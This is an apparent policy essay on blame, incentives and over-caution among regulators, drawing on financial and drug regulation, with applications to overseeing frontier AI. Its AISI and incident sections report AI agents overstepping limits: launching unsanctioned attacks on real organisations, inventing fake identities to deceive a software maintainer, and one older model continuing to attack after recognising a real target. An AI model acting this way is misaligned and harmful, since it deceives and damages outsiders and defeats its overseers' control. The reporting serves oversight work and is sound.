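Britain's AISI made a prediction of the last kind about Zero Energy, its hardest test of hacking ability. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two did, so AISI had underestimated what models could do. If it had put the chance of a model solving the test at 10%, its penalty would have been 0.81. A tester's judgement is hard to assess from one bad forecast, but much easier to assess from fifty forecasts.

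A finding can be reproduced and still be wrong, because two teams using the same flawed test will make the same mistake. Even a correct finding that a model can break into a network doesn't show how likely anyone is to use it that way. Teams also rarely run the same test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 39% of the testing firm's "Hard" hacking challenges, up from 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but none at the top "Elite" level. AISI later found that GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run it completed. Both teams found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither confirmed the other's result because their tests differed.

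### Why IMF economists did not warn about the 2008 crisis

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies and is supposed to warn them about risks. It doesn't license banks or write their rules, so its economists had no approvals to defend before the financial crisis. They still gave few clear warnings. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) found that the IMF's main message between 2004 and 2007 was optimistic. One of its regular publications mentioned some of the risks, but in general terms and alongside a reassuring outlook. Almost half of survey respondents from the departments that assess individual countries said they seldom or never used it.

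Most IMF staff believed that markets would discipline themselves and that rich countries were unlikely to have a crisis. Those who disagreed had reasons to keep quiet. Several senior staff told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that strong dissent could "ruin one's career", and staff saw no penalty for conventional assessments that turned out to be wrong. Giving a warning was therefore riskier for these economists than missing a crisis. Critics say the opposite about drug reviewers. Staff also doubted that management would support them against powerful governments. One said of the IMF's largest shareholders, "you're owned by these governments". The evaluators found no overt pressure from the United States to change the IMF's messages, but thought self-censorship was significant.

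In a reply published with the evaluation, IMF staff (2011) objected that "groupthink" described the failure as much as it explained it. They pointed out that the vast majority of financial experts had also missed the crisis, and that IMF staff had lacked important data about banks' hidden risks. Fear of IMF managers can't explain why outsiders made the same mistake, so it was probably not the main cause. But that fear would have made it harder for anyone at the IMF who saw the danger to correct the others.

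The evaluators proposed a risk unit that would report directly to management, and recommended that the IMF be ready to "err more often" towards emphasising risks. Staff thought the unit would duplicate existing work. They also warned that leaning towards alarm would encourage a routine recitation of risks, which would produce more false alarms and lead governments to pay less attention. Paying a bounty for every warning would create the same problem. An economist who lists twenty risks without probabilities can never be shown to be wrong, so each risk needs a probability if the warnings are to be scored.

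Later reforms didn't fully solve the problem. When the IMF Independent Evaluation Office followed up in 2014, national officials appreciated the progress but said warnings about the euro crisis had been neither timely nor clear.

### Warnings that officials must answer

A warning helps only if someone acts on it. In 2010 the European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to look for dangers to the whole financial system. The board can issue warnings and recommendations, but it can't regulate banks or force governments to do anything. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) requires anyone who receives a recommendation to report what they did about it and justify any failure to act. This "act or explain" duty doesn't apply to warnings. If the board finds a justification inadequate, it informs the European Parliament and national governments. When the recommendation is public,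 the Parliament can question the board's chair about it.

The ESRB has issued 18 warnings to individual countries about their housing markets, but only eight recommendations on the subject. It describes compliance with those recommendations as good. A Financial Forum article attributed this partly to the duty to explain and the threat of publicity, and partly to who sits on the board. The heads of national central banks cast most of the votes, and a recommendation needs a two-thirds majority. The board may therefore avoid recommending anything its members would find hard to accept, which would make compliance look better than it is.

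A duty to answer warnings could make officials too cautious. An official who has to explain ignoring a warning but never has to explain following one will find it safer to follow every warning. The duty should therefore also apply when testers find that a restricted AI model is less dangerous than officials had feared. The officials should then have to lift the restriction or explain why they are keeping it.

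### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI comes closer than any other public body to doing this job for AI. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and says the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. AISI can't block a release, so it can report an alarming result without having to decide whether the model should stay on sale.

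On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), unlike in an earlier test, nobody had deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to find their own route to administrative control of the company's research systems. Both succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168.

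AISI also published the weaknesses of its test. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were trying to stop the models. A misconfigured network router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A second team could repeat the test with the router fixed to find out how much this helped them.

Another agency acted on the finding. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, told them to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take old systems offline if they could not protect them properly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre added that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The finding led to better defences without anyone having to withdraw a model.

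Any decision to restrict the models was largely up to OpenAI. The company's "Critical" threshold covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and was strengthening its safeguards in response. AISI's result is strong evidence that the model had reached it. But OpenAI wrote the threshold and decides what happens when a model crosses it, so AISI's influence depends on a company it also needs for access.

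This dependence could discourage AISI from criticising developers. It gets models through voluntary agreements, as Henrys reported in *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities*, and Anthropic declined to have it test Mythos 5.1. An institute that might lose access to the next model has a reason to soften its findings, as IMF economists did with powerful governments. AISI's record so far suggests it has resisted this pressure. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it reported that the model carried out forbidden attacks more often than its predecessors. AISI ran these tests before the model came out, so OpenAI could have used the results when deciding whether to release it. The public did not get them until September 28, after the release.

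AISI may also feel pressure to exaggerate risks. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation for catching unsafe behaviour can work like a bounty, and a test that a model solves in a few hours makes better news than one it fails. However, AISI also publishes reassuring results, such as its July finding with its American counterpart that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was behind the leading American models at hacking. A legal right to test models would protect AISI from developers, and regularly scoring its forecasts would show whether it tended to overstate or understate risks.

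### Reporting AI incidents

Bodies that look for risks can also cause harm. In late July 2026, AISI ran one hacking test 122 times on seven models. It gave them live internet access and switched off some safeguards. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reported that in 10 of the runs, AI agents acted against real people or organisations. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident in about an hour.

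AISI disclosed all this a week later, and has since explained what caused it and how it has improved its security. That was commendably open, but AISI was largely investigating itself. In aviation, an independent investigator would have asked whether the managers should have approved the test.

Developers have also disclosed incidents voluntarily. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and initially found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. An outside testing firm had set up its network wrongly, leaving the models connected to the internet. The newest model identified its target as real and stopped, while an older one also identified its target as real but continued. Another developer could use this to improve its tests, just as TWA's pilots could have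 used United's warning.

Mandatory reporting covers much less. California's 2025 law gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. California's definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack on the software project would probably not have qualified, because it injured nobody and its targets were outsiders.

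These laws can punish a developer for failing to report, but they don't offer the protection that pilots get for reporting promptly, so developers have a reason to interpret the definition narrowly. Voluntary disclosure carries risks too. The Federal Trade Commission may have had good reasons to seek testimony about the summer's incidents, but a company will probably take that into account when deciding whether to reveal its next near miss.

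A system modelled on NASA's would send reports of near misses to a body with no power to punish anyone. It would protect developers and their employees who reported quickly, unless they had acted deliberately or somebody had been seriously hurt. Anonymity would be harder to guarantee than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a description of the incident might be enough to identify the company.

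If the system worked, the number of reported incidents would rise sharply, as it did in Denmark. Officials would need to explain this in advance, because legislators might mistake better reporting for growing danger and demand stricter rules. Reports of near misses would also show how often a feared failure caused no harm, which would help officials estimate p.

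## Legal objectives and how officials are judged after a failure

An official with a good estimate of a model's danger may still refuse to approve it for fear of blame. Legislators can try to change this by requiring the regulator to consider what the public loses from a refusal, and by changing how inquiries judge officials after an approval goes wrong. British finance is a useful test of both approaches. Parliament gave the financial regulators a legal duty of the first kind in 2023, and one of them later asked ministers to say how much failure they would tolerate.

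### Britain's growth objective for financial regulators

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) a secondary objective to help the British economy, and financial services in particular, compete internationally and grow in the medium to long term. This objective doesn't override their main ones, such as protecting consumers and keeping banks sound.

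In the formula for an official who cares only about blame, b is the blame for each unit of benefit lost through a wrongful refusal. A legal duty to consider growth raises b only if somebody notices when a regulator neglects the duty and can hold the regulator to account. In Britain, the regulators publish yearly reports and performance figures, and a House of Lords committee questions them.

The FCA's *Our secondary objective* explains that the duty applies to rules and general policies, but not to individual authorisation, supervision or enforcement decisions. An official deciding whether to authorise a new firm therefore has no duty under it to consider the harm of refusing. An AI oversight body would mostly make decisions about individual models, so if legislators copied the British clause, it would not cover most of the body's important decisions.

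A duty can also fail because nobody checks whether it is followed. Since 2017, a "Growth Duty" has required many other British regulators to consider economic growth. According to the National Audit Office's *DBT and HMT must improve support for regulators to kickstart economic growth*, the business department never monitored how regulators carried out the duty, so it couldn't assess the effect or hold them to account. Nearly three-quarters of the regulators surveyed by the office said they were taking specific steps to implement the duty, but this is self-reported.

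### What the Lords committee found

The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee spent more than a year examining the 2023 objective and published *Growing Pains* in June 2025. Baroness Noakes, who now chairs the committee, summarised the findings in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2026). Firms said the regulators inundated them with requests for information and took far too long to authorise new businesses. The committee saw a culture of risk aversion behind these complaints. The Investment Association, a trade body, told it that the industry's compliance, legal and audit staff had almost tripled since 2009. The head of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan said the direct cost of regulation was at least six times higher in Britain than in the firm's next most expensive country.

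Much of this evidence came from firms that would save money if regulation were lighter. Lord Vaux, a member of the committee, acknowledged that it might be anecdotal. The government declined to benchmark British regulators against foreign ones, saying comparison was difficult. The committee showed that firms found British regulation slow and expensive, but it had no estimate of the harm the regulators were preventing. Without one, it couldn't weigh both kinds of error and establish that the regulators were too cautious.

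Witnesses were franker in private than in public. Miles Celic, who runs the lobby group TheCityUK, said one person feared that public criticism of the regulator would lead to an "enforcement punishment beating later". This supports the suspicion that AI developers would complain less once they needed a regulator's approval for every new model. If the companies that know most about wrongful refusals don't complain, b stays low whatever the law requires.

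Vaux had some sympathy for the regulators. He said politicians could easily tell them to tolerate more risk, but the regulators knew they would still be blamed for a serious failure. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, speaking for the opposition in Hansard's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report)* (2026), pointed out that the costs of regulatory failure are more obvious than those of overreach. Critics of the FDA have made the same point about drug regulation since the 1970s.

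### What changed by 2026

In its reply to the committee, the FCA said it had started or finished work on most of the recommendations. It had decided 99.1% of all applications within the legal time limit, and half of those from new firms within four months. It declined to separately review how it deploys its supervisors. Lord Kestenbaum, another committee member, complained that the reply amounted to "Nothing to see here". Noakes said the PRA was unreceptive to relying more on judgement when it sets banks' capital requirements.

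By July 2026 both regulators could report some results. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee publishes FCA and PRA correspondence* (2026) reported that the FCA had cut firms' reporting costs by more than £16 million a year and the PRA by about £26 million. These are small sums for an industry that produces about 9% of Britain's GDP. The FCA was already deciding 98.5% of applications on time in January 2025, so it had little room to improve on that measure. The FCA's *Annual report 2025/26* put the benefits of its work at £5.6 billion, or £7.2 for every £1 spent running it, but this is the FCA's own estimate, and it has an obvious reason to overstate the benefits.

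These figures don't measure over-caution, because a regulator can process applications faster and still refuse too many of them. The FCA's rule changes are better evidence that its attitude to risk has shifted. It relaxed its mortgage affordability rules and made it easier for ordinary savers to buy corporate bonds, and some borrowers and savers will probably lose money as a result.

The 2023 Act may have contributed little to this change. Ministers were pressing all regulators to support growth, and in January 2025 they replaced the chair of the competition authority because they wanted a stronger focus on growth. A regulator could learn from this that officials who neglect growth might lose their jobs, a risk that the objective itself does not create. Noakes thought it was still unclear whether the regulators' culture was changing deeply.

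### The case against a growth objective

Critics of the objective argue that Britain has already tried something similar, with terrible results. Until 2013 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated both banks' soundness and their conduct. The law required it to have regard to the desirability of keeping Britain competitive in finance. Royal Bank of Scotland collapsed in 2008 and needed £45.5 billion from taxpayers. *The Failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the FSA's own report, described sustained political pressure for a "light touch" and for attention to London's competitive position. When Parliament broke up the FSA, it left the competitiveness clause out of the new law. The 2023 Act restored competitiveness as an objective, a stronger duty than the earlier requirement to have regard to it.

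In the formula, this is a warning that b can become too high. With the earlier numbers (B = 1, H = 9, a = 1), an official's approval threshold is the fair 10% when b is 1. If political pressure raises b to 2, the threshold becomes about 18%.

The historical evidence only partly supports the critics. American regulators had no matching duty to keep the industry competitive, yet they also failed to restrain banks before 2008. The clause may have mattered less than the politicians, who could have demanded light regulation without it. Vaux thought regulation had swung too far towards eliminating risk after the crisis, but warned that it might now swing the other way.

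Critics can also question whether the objective measures the right benefit. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the Lords committee complained that the government had produced no evidence linking financial sector growth to growth in the wider economy. Noakes cited a finding by the campaign group Positive Money that only 6% of bank lending in the previous year had gone into productive investment. An AI regulator with a growth objective would face the same problem, because a developer's revenue is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to what the public gains from a model.

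If legislators give officials enough objectives and considerations, the officials can defend almost any decision by citing one of them. Vaux complained that Parliament kept lengthening the list of things regulators must consider. A bill now before Parliament would shorten the list by removing the duty to have regard to certain regulatory principles. One of these principles is that a burden should be proportionate to its expected benefits, which is close to the weighing that over-cautious officials neglect. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Services Regulation Committee publishes letter* (2026), the Lords committee feared that the change would effectively eliminate the framework for holding the regulators to account. The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) page showed the bill in the House of Commons in late November.

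### Asking ministers how much failure they will accept

In December 2024 the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, asked regulators for ideas to promote growth. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, replied on January 16 in *A new approach to ensure regulators and regulations support growth* (2025). He offered to simplify mortgage rules, relax identity checks on small transactions and remove the £100 limit on contactless payments, on the condition that the government and Parliament accept that the FCA would take greater risks and that "there will be failures". He suggested "metrics for tolerable failures" to support this.

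For mortgages, such a metric might work as follows. Suppose ministers agree that looser rules can lead to repossessions on up to 1% of new loans. If lenders make 100,000 loans, the limit is 1,000 repossessions. A total of 1,050 could easily be bad luck, but 1,200 would be strong evidence that the rules were too loose. An official could point to the agreed figure when newspapers reported on families losing their homes.

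Rathi received no metric, but he told the Lords committee that the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had promised in writing to defend the system if deregulation led to failures, as Ridley reported for Reuters. Although he knew of no earlier minister who had done this, he still wanted a discussion of numbers. The FCA repeated the request in its reply to the committee that September. Early in 2026 its deputy chief executive, Sarah Pritchard, said in City AM's *FCA* that the regulator should not decide the country's appetite for risk alone, though she admitted that putting metrics on it could be difficult.

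Parliament and its auditors then took up the complaint. In January 2026, the National Audit Office found that the government hadn't defined the level of risk it wanted regulators to accept. Noakes said in March that the government's strategy for financial services had not addressed this. In May, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *"Time to act" if regulation is going to help deliver growth* called for "political cover" for regulators whom ministers want to be more open to risk. In June, the Public Accounts Committee's *Merging of regulators should be considered as businesses struggle with complexity* reported that the Treasury did not know what risks it expected regulators to take.

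Ministers may prefer to have no number, because without one they can take credit for growth and still blame the regulator for a failure. The government has announced a law that would let ministers give some regulators a "strategic steer" on growth, according to City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda*. Officials given a steer would know what to aim for, but not who would be blamed if they missed it.

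Reeves's promise also depended on her staying in office. She was still Chancellor in mid-July 2026, but Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) named John Healey in the post by late October. A regulator that loosened a rule in 2025 because of her letter could face a scandal in 2029 under a minister who never agreed to her promise.

### Whether a tolerance survives a scandal

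In *A New Regulator for the New Millennium* (2000), the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) said it would not try to prevent every failure, and it defended this position at greater length in *Reasonable Expectations* (2003). In September 2007, depositors queued outside branches of the mortgage lender Northern Rock in the first run on a British bank since the 19th century. A few months later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed in its duty as a regulator". In 2010 the government announced that it would abolish the agency.

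The case is discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on an agreed tolerance, though it is an imperfect test. The FSA had declared the tolerance itself, whereas Rathi wanted ministers and Parliament to share it. The FSA had also supervised Northern Rock badly, as its internal auditors found. Parliament could reasonably punish it for careless supervision, which a tolerance for failed banks doesn't excuse. But the policy did little to help anyone distinguish the FSA's mistakes from its bad luck.

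Rathi's requests show he wanted something firmer than the FSA's policy. A tolerance for failure is more likely to survive if it is a number, if the politicians who would lead the criticism have endorsed it, and if failures happen regularly and in small numbers. People are used to repossessions, for example, but after a single dramatic failure they ask who let it happen, and an average failure rate is a weak answer to that question.

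### Outcome bias

Psychologists have studied why people judge a decision by its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate the decisions of doctors, patients and gamblers. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor went ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died.

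The doctor had the same information in both versions, but the students rated the decision as better when the patient lived. The students who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but outcomes still did. A 2023 replication by Aiyer and colleagues, with 692 participants, also found a clear bias.

Sometimes a bad outcome is a legitimate reason to think less of a decision. An inquiry rarely knows everything an official knew, so a disaster is some evidence that the official missed a warning. This didn't apply to the students, because the story gave them the odds. Real inquiries are also prone to hindsight bias, which makes people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. If an official approves an AI model with a 5% chance of being dangerous and it turns out to be dangerous, reviewers may sincerely believe the chance was obviously 30%.

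Outcome bias matters a great deal for an official's incentives. Suppose a review is supposed to condemn only unsound approvals, meaning those with more than a 10% chance of danger at the time. After a disaster, it catches every unsound approval but also wrongly condemns a share c of sound ones. An official considering a sound approval then faces expected blame of p × c × aH and will approve the model when:

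p < bB / (bB + c × aH)

With b at 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the thresholds are:

| Share of sound approvals that reviewers condemn after a disaster | Highest chance of danger the official will accept |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 5.3% |
| 10% or less | 10% |

A fair review can therefore correct over-caution even if outsiders hardly notice wrongful refusals, but only if reviewers resist outcome bias at least nine times out of ten. Doing better than that wouldn't make officials too lenient, because reviewers would still condemn any approval with a risk above 10%. Raising b can make them too lenient, because an official under enough pressure to approve will accept too much danger.

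### Judging officials by how they decided

Outcome accountability means judging officials by how things turned out, while process accountability means judging them by how well they decided, given what they could have known. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that having to justify oneself often doesn't improve thinking. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who have already committed themselves to a position look for reasons why they were right. Accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and that cares about accuracy and how they reached their decision.

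An inquiry after an AI disaster would meet few of these conditions. Officials would already have made their decisions, and they could guess what an angry legislature wanted to hear.

An experiment in *Deescalation Strategies* (Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, 1992) is directly relevant to officials who have an earlier approval to defend. Business students chose which of a brewery's products should get extra marketing money, learned that their choice had done badly, and then divided up more money. Students who expected to be judged on how they made the decision put less into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on its results. In the earlier formula for withdrawing an approved model, judging officials on how they decided would lower r, the blame for revealing a mistake, because a sound approval that turned out badly would no longer count as a mistake.

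Later experiments found limits to this advantage. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (2011), Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga asked people to make predictions from several clues. Process accountability produced better judgements than outcome accountability when each clue simply added to or subtracted from the answer. It had no advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Assessing AI risk often resembles this second, harder task. For example, a model's skill at finding software flaws may be harmless by itself but dangerous once the model has internet access.

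In the largest study, *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be judged on their accuracy, their reasoning or both. Forecasters judged on accuracy, a form of outcome accountability, made better forecasts than those judged on reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those judged on reasoning wrote explanations that were more useful to other people. Judging forecasters on both preserved some of each benefit.

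These forecasters learned the answers to many questions, and the scoring penalised false alarms as well as misses. An official who approves frontier models gets little feedback, and nearly all of it is about one kind of error. The tournament therefore supports scoring testers on frequent, near-term predictions. Decisions about catastrophes produce too few results to score, so the only fair option is to judge how officials made them.

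### When process becomes paperwork

The main drawback of process accountability is that officials may protect themselves by completing steps that do not improve their decisions. An official who will have to show that the file is complete has a reason to order another test even if no result would change the decision. With the earlier numbers, the delay for a third test of a model caused more harm than the test prevented, but an official could still want the third certificate.

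American company law went through something similar. Courts generally don't punish directors for a business decision that turns out badly if the directors informed themselves properly and acted in good faith. In 1985 Delaware's highest court held the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, liable for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting at which they saw hardly any documents. Boards became more careful and began routinely paying banks for "fairness opinions", in which the bank states that a price is fair. These opinions can contain useful analysis, but a board that has already made up its mind can buy one to protect itself.

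Box-ticking can make officials lenient as well as strict. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank kept gathering evidence partly because they felt pressure to show due process before criticising the bank. A checklist for AI would also go out of date quickly. An official who ran every test on a list written in January could defend approving a model in September, even if the model had an ability nobody had thought to test for.

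Reviewers can limit outcome bias by asking officials to write, before the result is known, a short record of the estimated chance of danger, the expected harm and benefit, the strongest argument against the decision, and what would change it. They could also grade a random sample of decisions every year, including refusals, before anyone knows how the approvals turned out. Outcome bias can't affect those grades, and an official with good grades could cite them after a disaster. Officials might still learn to write persuasive files, so the graders would have to check some of the underlying tests themselves.

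### Immunity from lawsuits

British law already generally prevents people who lose money from suing the financial regulators, the FCA and the PRA, or their staff for damages, unless the regulator acted in bad faith or breached human rights law. The bad-faith exception still allows some very large cases. Creditors of BCCI, a bank that collapsed in 1991, sued the Bank of England for about £850 million. The opening speeches alone took most of a year, and the creditors abandoned the case in 2005.

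Immunity is a weaker remedy for over-caution than it looks, because it also stops companies from claiming damages for wrongful refusals. The official's threshold depends only on the ratio of b to a, so reducing the penalties for both kinds of error can leave it unchanged. Immunity also doesn't protect officials from bad headlines or lost careers, which probably worry them more than lawsuits.

People can sue the US federal government for negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court used this exception to reject a $100 million claim over how federal regulators had supervised a savings institution in Texas. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), it let a family sue over a polio vaccine that had given their baby the disease. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data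 that the rules required. The Court held that officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory step.

If Congress required a particular test before anyone could release a frontier model, the government could be liable for skipping the test, but probably not for misjudging an ambiguous result. That would encourage officials to complete the required steps without making them afraid to grant a reasonable approval. But it would give them little reason to look for dangers that the required test doesn't cover.

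### Mandatory reviews after a failure

Britain and the United States both require reviews after certain financial failures. Under Britain's Financial Services Act 2012, the FCA must investigate and report to the Treasury if there was a significant failure to protect consumers and a serious regulatory failure seems to have contributed. The PRA has a similar duty, and the Treasury can also order an investigation.

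The Treasury used this power after London Capital & Finance collapsed in January 2019. The company had sold about £237 million of risky bonds to roughly 11,600 people, many of whom were reassured because the FCA had authorised it. Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a retired judge, reported in 2020 that the FCA had not supervised the company effectively. She named three senior figures as responsible, including Andrew Bailey, who had run the FCA and was by then governor of the Bank of England. She refused Bailey's request to remove the references to personal responsibility, and he remained governor.

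The FCA afterwards examined applicants more strictly, and more of them failed or withdrew. The stricter checks may have been overdue, given what Gloster found, but no law required a second inquiry into whether they were keeping out good firms.

US law requires a review when a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund a "material loss", which now generally means more than $50 million. The inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank has six months to explain why the loss happened and recommend how to prevent another. Because the trigger is fixed, the supervisor can't avoid scrutiny and politicians can't choose which failures to investigate. The inspector general also doesn't report to the staff under review.

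Both systems start with a loss, so they examine only officials who were too lenient, which raises a and leaves b unchanged. The prospect of a review can be useful after an approval, because it gives an official more reason to act on a problem before it grows, but before an approval it makes refusal safer for the official. A legislature could correct the imbalance by requiring an equally independent review when an AI oversight body holds a model back for longer than a set period, or later clears it without finding any danger. The restriction of Fable 5 in June 2026 would have been long enough to qualify for such a review if the period were two weeks.

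### Whether a legislature could set a tolerance for AI catastrophes

A legislature can state in law how much catastrophic risk it will accept, as the Netherlands has done for floods. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people there in 1953, engineers worked out how strong the country's dykes should be by weighing the cost of building them against the damage from a flood. Since 2017, Dutch law has set a maximum yearly chance of failure for each stretch of the main defences, ranging from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 for most stretches. Nobody knows whether the public would still accept these limits after a major flood, because none has happened since.

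Dutch engineers have long records of water levels and can calculate how a dyke will respond, but AI testers have nothing comparable. Suppose a legislature accepted a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per release. Over 50 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5% if officials kept to that limit, and about 39% if the true risk was 1% per release. Someone who had thought the 0.1% and 1% rates equally likely should conclude after a catastrophe that there was an 89% chance that the officials had exceeded the limit, so the agreed figure would help the prosecution more than the defence.

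Politicians would also be judged harshly for stating an acceptable probability of catastrophe. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues told people about a hospital manager who could spend $1 million on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought less of a manager who deliberated for a long time, even if the manager then chose to save the boy. A legislator who voted to accept a small chance of thousands of deaths could expect much harsher treatment. California's 2025 law on frontier AI avoids the problem by defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, without setting an acceptable probability.

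For lesser risks, a tolerance is more realistic. Officials can count how often people get past a model's safeguards, how much fraud involves AI, and how many harmless requests a classifier blocks. They could set limits on both the harm that gets through and the harmless requests that are blocked, so that a developer couldn't meet the safety target by making the model useless. With data from millions of conversations, officials would soon know whether a model was within the limits. As in the mortgage example, they could tell whether a bad week was due to bad luck or a bad rule.

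For catastrophic risks, legislators could instead approve a procedure that implies an acceptable level of risk without stating it as a number of deaths. Drug regulators do this when they accept a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass a trial, a figure few patients have heard of. An AI law could specify the tests a model must undergo, who sets the passing standard and how often they must update it. It could also require any later inquiry to judge officials by what they could have known at the time. Legislators could repeal that requirement during a scandal, but they would have to pass another law to do so. A minister's written promise, by contrast, can lapse when the minister leaves office.

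## Deadlines, default outcomes and the burden of proof

Even if legislators can't agree on how much risk to accept, they can set a default outcome, which is what happens to an AI model if the oversight body reaches its deadline without a decision. If the default is refusal, an official can block a model by asking for one more test, and never has to sign a refusal. If the default is release, an official who wants to block the model has to decide to do so and then defend that decision.

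### How the default changes an official's choice

People tend to blame others more for harmful actions than for equally harmful inaction. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron told students about a tennis player who knew that an ingredient in a dish would make his opponent ill. Many students thought he behaved worse if he recommended the dish than if he said nothing while his opponent ordered it, although he wanted his opponent to become ill in both cases.

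The formula for an official who cares only about blame can include this. Let k be the blame for a mistake made by doing nothing, as a share of the blame for the same mistake made by acting. If silence means refusal, the official releases a model when:

p < kbB / (kbB + aH)

If silence means release, the official lets the model through when:

p < bB / (bB + k × aH)

With the earlier numbers (B = 1, H = 9, a = 1, b = 0.1), the highest chance of danger that the official accepts is:

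| Blame for doing nothing, compared with acting | Silence means refusal | Silence means release |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Half | 0.55% | 2.2% |
| A tenth | 0.11% | 10% |

If people blame inaction half as much as action, changing the default makes the official four times as tolerant of danger, but the official's threshold is still much stricter than the fair one of 10%. If a developer's complaints also raise b to 0.5, the official's threshold reaches 10%. Changing the default can also make the official too lenient. If b is 0.5 and people blame inaction only a quarter as much as action, the official accepts an 18% chance of danger. After a famous disaster, people may blame an official more for missing the deadline than for mistakenly approving a system, in which case changing the default would have little effect.

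Automatic release also lets through models that nobody has examined. Suppose an office receives eight models but has time to review only five, and its reviews stop 90% of dangerous models. If the other three go on sale automatically, the share of dangerous models that reach the public rises from 10% to about 44%. If a missed deadline means refusal instead, the office blocks three models only because of its workload. Automatic release therefore requires enough staff and some control over how many models developers can submit at once.

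### What happened when Congress changed the default

Under the 1938 drug law, approval was automatic 60 days after a company applied. The FDA could extend the period to 180 days, but to refuse a drug it had to offer the company a hearing and find a fault with the drug or its tests.

The application for thalidomide reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA, in September 1960. It would be approved automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. Shortly before the deadline, she told the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which meant the 60 days would start again when it resubmitted. She did this repeatedly, and was still asking for evidence in November 1961, when doctors in Germany connected the drug to birth defects. Thalidomide avoided automatic approval only because Kelsey kept finding gaps in the application while the company pressed her to hurry.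 Congress ended automatic approval in 1962.

Chemicals provide a more recent comparison. From 1976, an American company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days in advance, and could go ahead if the agency took no action. By 2005 the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 chemicals it had reviewed, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2016 Congress reversed the default, so companies had to wait for the EPA's decision. If the agency missed its deadline, it had to refund the company's fee, but the company still couldn't start production. The GAO reported in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that the EPA had since finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days.

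The delays can be explained without fear of blame. The 2016 law gave the EPA more to examine, and the Government Accountability Office attributed much of the problem to poor workforce planning. But the default determined what happened when the agency was short of staff. Before 2016, it let chemicals through with little scrutiny, whereas afterwards companies had to wait for its decisions.
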